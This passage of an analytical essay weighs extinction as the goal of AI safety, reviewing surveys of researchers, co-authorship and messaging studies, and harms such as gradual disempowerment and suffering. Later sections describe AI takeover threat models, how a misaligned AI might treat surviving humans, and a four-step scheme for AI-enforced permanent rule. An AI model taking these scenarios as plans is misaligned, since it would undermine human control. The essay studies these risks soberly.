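| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
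| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people gave an answer that O'Donovan and colleagues classed as existential risk. The team presents this finding as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

The result is striking, but it depends on how the answers are sorted. Someone who wrote about humans losing control of AI might appear under alignment, advanced AI or disempowerment. Adding the last five rows of the table gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one of them. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

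Bias, a central concern of AI ethics, was named only slightly more often than existential risk. Even the most common worry accounted for barely a tenth of the answers, so by this measure neither community, nor any other, is working on what most AI researchers worry about most.

Asking for a single greatest worry also leaves out people's other worries. When the same survey let people choose any number of harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation (Tech Brew, 2025), almost nine times the share who named it as their greatest worry. So although only 3.4% of researchers put existential risk first, many more may worry about it.

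Some of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most things as well as people, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI wasn't inevitable. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Someone who thinks AI will never be that powerful can care about human survival as much as anyone and still see no point in organising a field around preventing extinction.

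These answers are more than two years old, and AI has become much more capable since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024, only 9% of the University College London sample thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can favour slowing AI development because of jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

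### Why a probability question gives a different picture

In one of the best-known surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was about 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

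The same person could easily give both answers, although this group sounds far more frightened than the one in London's survey. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out and is certain that criminals will use it for fraud. That researcher would say 5% when asked for the probability of extinction, and fraud when asked for one worry.

The probability question raises extinction with every respondent, including people who would never have brought it up. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which the London team counted separately. An answer of 5% could be a careful estimate, or the number people choose when something seems unlikely but they don't want to rule it out. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

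Who gets asked matters too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. Mitchell ignored an invitation to the survey and suspects that the people who reply to such emails are more junior or keener to be heard. The same could be true of the London survey, which most recipients also ignored.

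It is still a little odd for a researcher to believe the 5% and worry more about fraud, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an average of 400 million deaths. Perhaps the researcher thinks extinction is a long way off, or that nothing can be done about it, or doesn't multiply the probability by the number of deaths. Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern among the American public, who thought extinction was possible but didn't put it first.

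In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. This is encouraging for a minimal shared objective, because some people who think the danger is exaggerated still want their colleagues to take it seriously.

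However, the sample was small. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the arguments. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. That might help, but the experts' lack of worry could also explain why they know so little, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

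### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

The apparent split between the two camps depends heavily on how the study assigns people to them. Roytburg and Miller drew up a list of 114 safety keywords and another of 102 ethics keywords. A paper that matches only safety keywords is "pure" safety, one that matches only ethics keywords is "pure" ethics, and one that matches both is mixed. The study labels authors the same way, based on all their papers combined. The network includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics, and 51% are mixed.

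Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, but they don't say how they count links to mixed authors, the half of researchers who belong to neither camp. Their other figures suggest that the 83.1% is based on only two groups, with no separate group for mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of links involving a safety researcher go to another safety researcher, and that 68.2% of links involving an ethics researcher go to another ethics researcher. For every 100 links between the camps, there must then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within one camp. The same calculation also matches, to within rounding, the figures they give after removing the best-connected 100, 200, 300 and 400 authors.

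They can't have left out the mixed authors, either. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both of their labels. A safety keyword in the paper would mean the ethics author was no longer pure, and an ethics keyword would mean the same for the safety author. So if the labels work as described, two pure authors from different camps can never have written a paper together, and leaving out everyone else would give a figure of 100%. Most likely, the study put each mixed author in one camp, perhaps according to which keywords they used more. In that case, a collaboration between two people who both publish on safety and ethics could count as one within a single camp.

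Another problem with taking labels from papers is that co-authors would tend to look alike even if nobody cared which camp anyone else was in. If five people write a safety paper together, all five pick up its safety keywords, and the ten links between them are likely to count as links within safety. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random among the authors, and the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled versions. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the test can't separate this effect from a real preference for one's own camp.

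The finding that links between the fields are fragile is weaker than it sounds, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network however it is divided. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, and the figure is still 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled. The paper's summary gives the result as 5% of papers being responsible for more than 85% of the connections, but the figures in the results are for authors.

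Roytburg and Miller also measured what share of researcher pairs can be connected through five co-authorship steps. The share was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. With the camp labels shuffled, it was 21.5% for pairs from different camps, so there does seem to be some separation. But ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect to one another than to safety researchers, which one wouldn't expect from a schism.

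"Safety" in this study covers much more than extinction. Only one of the eight groups of safety keywords is about catastrophic and existential outcomes. Others cover subjects such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). A researcher who has never thought about extinction can therefore easily be classified as a safety researcher.

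### What else could divide them?

Even if the two fields never collaborated, the extinction goal might not be the reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious four risks were, and rated human extinction and biased decisions as more serious than the other two. Yet technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines much less than the other researchers did.

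In this group, then, disagreement over extinction doesn't explain who works with whom. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so people whom talk of extinction had driven from the field probably weren't there.

The interviews suggest more ordinary explanations, including differences in method. Technical researchers mostly run experiments on computers, while many ethics researchers study people, which is slow and expensive. One interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI. Some technical researchers also distrusted small interview studies or didn't know how to judge them.

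Researchers' training can also keep them apart. A doctoral student interested in AI's social effects had a supervisor who only wanted to improve test scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student, who worked on theory, avoided studying people for fear that colleagues would see it as "woman" research. Neither student mentioned extinction as the obstacle.

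Institutions reinforce these habits. AI ethics has its own conferences, while safety researchers often publish through laboratories, general machine learning conferences and online forums. A young researcher who needs publications has good reason to write for only one of these audiences. Universities also have committees that approve research on human subjects, and many companies and non-profits don't, so such research is easier to do in some places than in others.

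Money may also divide researchers. An interviewee of Bo and colleagues said that even at the joint conference, "the safety groups have money and presence". In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Someone who lost a job this way might resent AI safety without having any opinion about extinction.

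Funding is hard to separate from the goal, though. Some donors fund AI safety because they fear extinction. If their money causes resentment, the goal has helped divide researchers, even if everyone agrees extinction would be terrible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding and differences between the communities may be the main causes of the most hostile disputes, but they studied only research papers.

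Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to get. Researchers could compare how often people collaborated across the two fields before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, although a lot else changed that year. They could interview people who considered working on AI safety and decided against it. Best of all, a funder could advertise the same research grants in two versions, one of which mentions extinction, send each researcher one version at random, and compare who applies.

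## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Talk of extinction could do harm even if it put no researchers off AI safety. Many AI ethics researchers think it takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

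Others had objected that spring. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, criticized the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted attention on stolen data, exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. At Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) asked people to "focus our attention on problems of today".

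The objection contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The simplest is that attention is limited, so a minister who spends an hour on extinction has one less hour for wrongful arrests or deepfake pornography.

Critics also say that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation. In a passage reposted by the AI Now Institute, *Nature*'s editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accuse company laboratories of using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still held this view in 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate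 says* quoted her describing the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

Critics also claim that a narrow group sets the agenda. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Gebru and her colleagues wanted a say for artists, gig workers, immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

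### Is attention a fixed pool?

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström uses a simple model in which two neighbouring fields draw on a common pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, one field can gain attention only at the other's expense. But news about one field might also convince people that the whole subject matters, which would enlarge the pool.

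Suppose the public gives AI 100 units of attention, 30 to safety and 70 to ethics, and a frightening statement about extinction raises safety to 50. Ethics then falls to 50 if the total stays at 100, but rises to 80 if the total grows to 130. Ethics loses attention only if the total grows by less than the 20 units that safety gained. So even if attention is limited, as critics say, extinction talk may not reduce the attention their own work gets.

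Price, a philosopher, objects to *Nature*'s editorial on other grounds. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. On this reasoning, anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure they are right. This is a good argument for giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about wrongful arrests.

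### What happens when people read about extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

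Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

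Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the experiment didn't include that question.

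| Rating | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As expected, the headlines raised people's ratings of existential risk, but only by 0.28 points, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single point. Most of the changes in ratings of present harms were also upwards, which fits better with total attention growing than with a fixed amount being divided between the two.

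The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. Critics predict this effect, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

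Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones. In an earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, people who had read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems.

These ratings can't fully test a claim about limited attention, though, because participants can give every harm a 9 without choosing among them, as a newspaper editor must when filling the front page. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked outcomes by impact, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but the main test uses the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also a poor approximation of years of news coverage.

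### Who gets the money, and who shapes the law?

The experiments measure what members of the public say they are concerned about. Even if public concern doesn't change, a foundation could move its grants away from present harms, and a legislature could spend less time on them.

Häggström also cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, who works in AI governance, of what happened after extinction became big news that spring. Google searches for most AI ethics organisations and advocates held steady or rose. Grunewald estimated that a large rise in searches about existential risk (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Grunewald found little clear change for most other topics.

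Funders also kept giving money to AI ethics. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

This is useful as history but weak evidence about causes. ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, and interest in all AI topics was rising. Grunewald adjusted for general interest in AI but had to assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search. Foundations may also take months to approve grants, so some decisions could predate the extinction headlines. And ethics organisations might have received even more funding if nobody had mentioned extinction.

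Whether research money is a fixed pool probably depends on whose money it is. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Many of them presumably would not have paid for research on discrimination instead. But a company may have a single budget for responsible AI, and reports of firms investing in safety while cutting their trust and safety teams look more like the fixed pool that critics describe. To settle the question, researchers would have to trace what particular funders stopped paying for when they started paying for work on extinction.

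Policymakers have addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous AI models, although President Trump revoked it in 2025. In one session in 2025, California's legislature passed a law on AI companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes both laws and adds that Illinois has since required annual independent audits.

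The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the objection better. Three of its four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other processes were already dealing with present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from the House of Lords that apocalyptic fears must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems.

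The California law also counts against the claim that extinction talk helps companies avoid regulation, since fear of catastrophe was the reason for regulating them. Companies that want weaker rules can seek them more directly through political spending. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million.

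The critics have a stronger case about investment. Warnings that AI could be powerful enough to kill everyone may well have convinced some people that it was worth building. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the case for existential risk to a wide audience, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Filan has compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

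They also have a point about who sets the agenda. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the donors' money produced a supply of people who went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Gig workers had no such route, but they wouldn't gain one if people stopped talking about extinction. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1, according to the entrepreneur's essay. They would still have that access if ministers discussed only jobs and privacy.

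### Is extinction a good rallying point?

A goal that doesn't crowd out other concerns may still fail to motivate anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages.

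Jobs did best overall, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They had no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to do poorly. They accept that AI could cause extinction, and they hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to rules that also prevent catastrophe.

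However, "mobilise" means little here, because nobody had to sign or send anything. The scores are also relative, so a message that ranked last might still persuade many people who saw it alone. And three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, so one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers with no connection to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI, but their comparison of Google searches is suggestive. Searches for "AI regulation" barely changed after the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 with news about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

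A British trial got a similar result for extinction with a different method. The Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction did worst in both countries. The evidence for using any particular message instead is weaker, because jobs were only middling in Britain and the American test didn't include the environment.

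The essay also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to a protest in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest.

One commenter on the essay thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong. This person would refuse to join a movement devoted only to extinction risk, but would join one about harms that are plainly visible now.

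Some audiences do respond to warnings about extinction. With only three full-time staff, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But a message that works in a private meeting with a legislator may not work on a leaflet.

### A popular message or the right policy?

In 2026, several campaigners argued that AI safety needs much broader public support. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money, so safety advocates must ally themselves with people who already have reasons to fight. He expects Congress to pass something on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and thinks organised groups will decide what it contains. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns ordinary people about extinction, recommends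 reaching people by "side roads" such as data centres and children's safety.

Concerns other than extinction might lead to policies that also reduce the risk of extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that people worried about a tiny elite gaining too much power often want similar policies to people worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of public anger about chatbots and suicide, which could produce compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems.

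The researcher Anton Leicht thinks this plan will backfire. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that a movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be making an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but a drop in the chance of extinction isn't visible. He therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement, until politicians can satisfy it with policies that do nothing about the gravest danger.

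The data centre protests show what he means. If a town stops a data centre because of its water use, the company can build it elsewhere and train the same model. Trippenbach and colleagues accept a version of this worry, since anger about chatbots could lead only to parental controls. California's two laws show that a legislature can address both harms to children and catastrophic risks in the same year, but they were separate bills, so we can't say that concern about one produced the law on the other.

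Leicht also fears that organised campaigns would discredit existing support. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition mattered because it was plainly genuine. If safety donors had paid to create it, the industry could have dismissed it. He would rather see separate groups speak for young people, workers or artists on the issues they know. McCoy could reply that a rich industry can easily beat many small groups with no common plan. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, data-centre protesters and researchers who write about superintelligence.

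Sherman's side roads also raise a question of honesty. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust AI safety advocates' stated motives. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots may feel used if they later learn that its organisers were mostly thinking about extinction. The organisers could avoid this by talking about both dangers from the start, and the Zurich experiments suggest that this wouldn't make the parents less worried about chatbots.

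## Which grave harms could happen even if humanity survives?

Preventing extinction wouldn't guarantee people any say over how they live. They could survive the arrival of advanced AI and then spend the rest of history under a dictator or dependent on machines they can't control, and both futures would count as successes if survival were the only standard.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025), argues that humanity could lose power without anyone seizing it. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them educated and fairly content.

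The economy works in a similar way. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you earn money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did nearly every job more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

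Kulveit and colleagues think people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because losing one kind of power makes it harder to use the others. Companies that got rich from automation could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier laws and get richer still. AI systems would also produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes people's opinions. Until now, there has been a limit to how harmful an ideology can become, because a movement that destroys its followers has nobody left to spread its ideas. That limit disappears if machines can spread them.

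In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or government payments, but most economic activity has nothing to do with what they want. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, so someone who cares only about survival has a reason to prevent it. But the milder version could last forever with everyone well fed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that giving each AI system the goals its developers intended wouldn't be enough to prevent either version, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

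### Smaller harms that add up

Kasirzadeh proposed another slow route to disaster, which she calls accumulative risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises it as AI causing many moderate harms that reinforce one another, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

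A country might cope with fake videos that make people distrust official warnings, mass unemployment that reduces tax revenue, or cyberattacks that keep shutting down hospitals. But if it faced all three, a pandemic that it could have handled ten years earlier might bring down the government. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the irreversible collapse of society, which some people could survive. If she is right, work on fraud or surveillance also helps prevent an existential catastrophe, even if the researchers doing it never think about extinction.

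Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both of these gradual accounts leave out resistance. They include plenty of feedback that makes the situation worse and almost none that slows it down. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect machines to take their jobs and political power may revolt long before that happens.

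This is a good reason not to treat a slow slide into powerlessness as inevitable. The residents who stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania are a small example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. But he thinks the conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption. Resistance also has to come early enough, because a general strike is no longer a powerful threat once machines do the work.

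### Rulers who no longer need anyone

AI could also give a few people enormous power by doing exactly what they ask. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that AI could speed up its own development so much that a country with a small lead would soon have overwhelming military superiority. He also thinks people who seek this kind of power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so some might torture their enemies for fun.

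Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, made a mistake, lost a war or faced a rebellion. Advanced technology might prevent all of these. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime could also make its laws permanent. MacAskill, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how:

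1. The rulers train an AI system whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution.
2. They put it in charge of the machines that serve as police and soldiers, and have it prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. They store copies in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the others still have the same goal.

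He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Such a regime might not even need to spy on its citizens, because it could design new generations to approve of it.

The rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If they could stay in power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40. After ten steps, they would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But this process only works if the regime becomes more secure over time. With a 5% chance of failure at each step, it would have only about a 60% chance of completing all ten.

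Bad values could also become permanent without a dictator. Societies often change their moral views as one generation replaces another, and this might stop if people lived forever or could choose their children's beliefs. MacAskill also suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first people to settle a star system could keep it, and their values, indefinitely.

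### Suffering beyond humanity

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Human survival doesn't prevent such suffering, and survivors might cause it. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill writes that s-risks might be the top priority for some people, depending on their values and on how much anyone can do about s-risks.

Grave harm could come from a cruel ruler with control over billions of minds, or from threats. Someone might threaten to torture people unless a rival gives in, then carry out the threat to show that the next one is serious. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions threats as a possible reason for an AI to harm humans, and expects the results to be worse than death.

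Vast suffering can also happen without cruelty. Most people who buy meat don't want animals to suffer, but farmers raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, many of them in terrible conditions that keep costs down. Animals can't vote or buy anything, so neither governments nor markets respond to them directly. AI could help farmers pack animals in even more tightly, or help scientists make meat without animals, and either outcome would satisfy the goal of human survival alone.

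Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, but if they can, they might suffer. A company could copy a digital worker millions of times, and if the original was miserable, the copies probably would be too. Anyone who profits from their work has a reason to doubt that they feel anything. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) points out that people might have selfish reasons to deny AI systems any welfare rights, even if granting them were right.

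These possibilities are much more speculative than gradual disempowerment, and nobody can reliably estimate their probability. But they could involve so many minds that even a small chance would matter a great deal.

### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

A goal of only preventing extinction leaves out more grave harms if people would survive an AI takeover. In the discussion under *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), MacAskill gives a probability of more than 50%, and maybe 80% or more, that the human species would continue past 2100 if AI disempowered humanity.

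Like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would take so few resources that a slight motive would be enough. He estimates that sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. He adds that a superintelligence wouldn't need to kill everyone to win, and that it might spare us for reasons other than kindness, such as something like nostalgia, a wish to honour promises made to human allies, or a wish to study us.

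Greenblatt is less optimistic. He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. The largest danger, at about 15%, is that the AI's industry would make the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because rival AI systems were racing to expand and none could slow down without falling behind. The rest of the risk comes from the takeover itself and from AI systems whose goals include killing people.

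Billions of people could die even if humanity survives. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would cause human extinction 25% of the time and kill about 35% of people on average otherwise. Expected deaths are therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about half of everyone alive. One commenter on Hutchinson's post thinks the average is misleading, because a takeover would probably kill either under 5% of people or over 95%.

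The survivors' lives could also differ greatly. MacAskill suspects that in most of these futures people would feel fine about having lost control. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cares only slightly about us might boil the oceans and keep a few of us in a shelter.

Yudkowsky thinks an indifferent superintelligence wouldn't spare us anything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that a machine able to capture all the Sun's energy would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't give you that because he has no particular reason to. We couldn't count on trading with the machine for the sunlight either, since the machine might value the sunlight more than anything we could make with it.

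However, this argument is an answer to people who think a large solar system will protect us from machines that don't care about us at all. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted. MacAskill and Greenblatt agree that an AI with no motive to spare us would probably kill us, but they think a small motive is likely, while Yudkowsky and Soares don't. In the online resources for Chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which counts against the hope that an AI would keep us because we were useful.

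MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response. That figure isn't directly comparable with MacAskill's or Greenblatt's because it includes the chance that a takeover happens at all. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concluded that its thesis was unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The more hopeful estimates are also guesses, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and very speculative.

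The disagreement greatly affects how much of the danger a survival goal covers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover. If 90% of takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of extinction from takeover is 9%. If only 20% would, it is 2%, and a campaign aimed strictly at extinction would leave out most of the danger from takeover.

### Survival multiplied by quality

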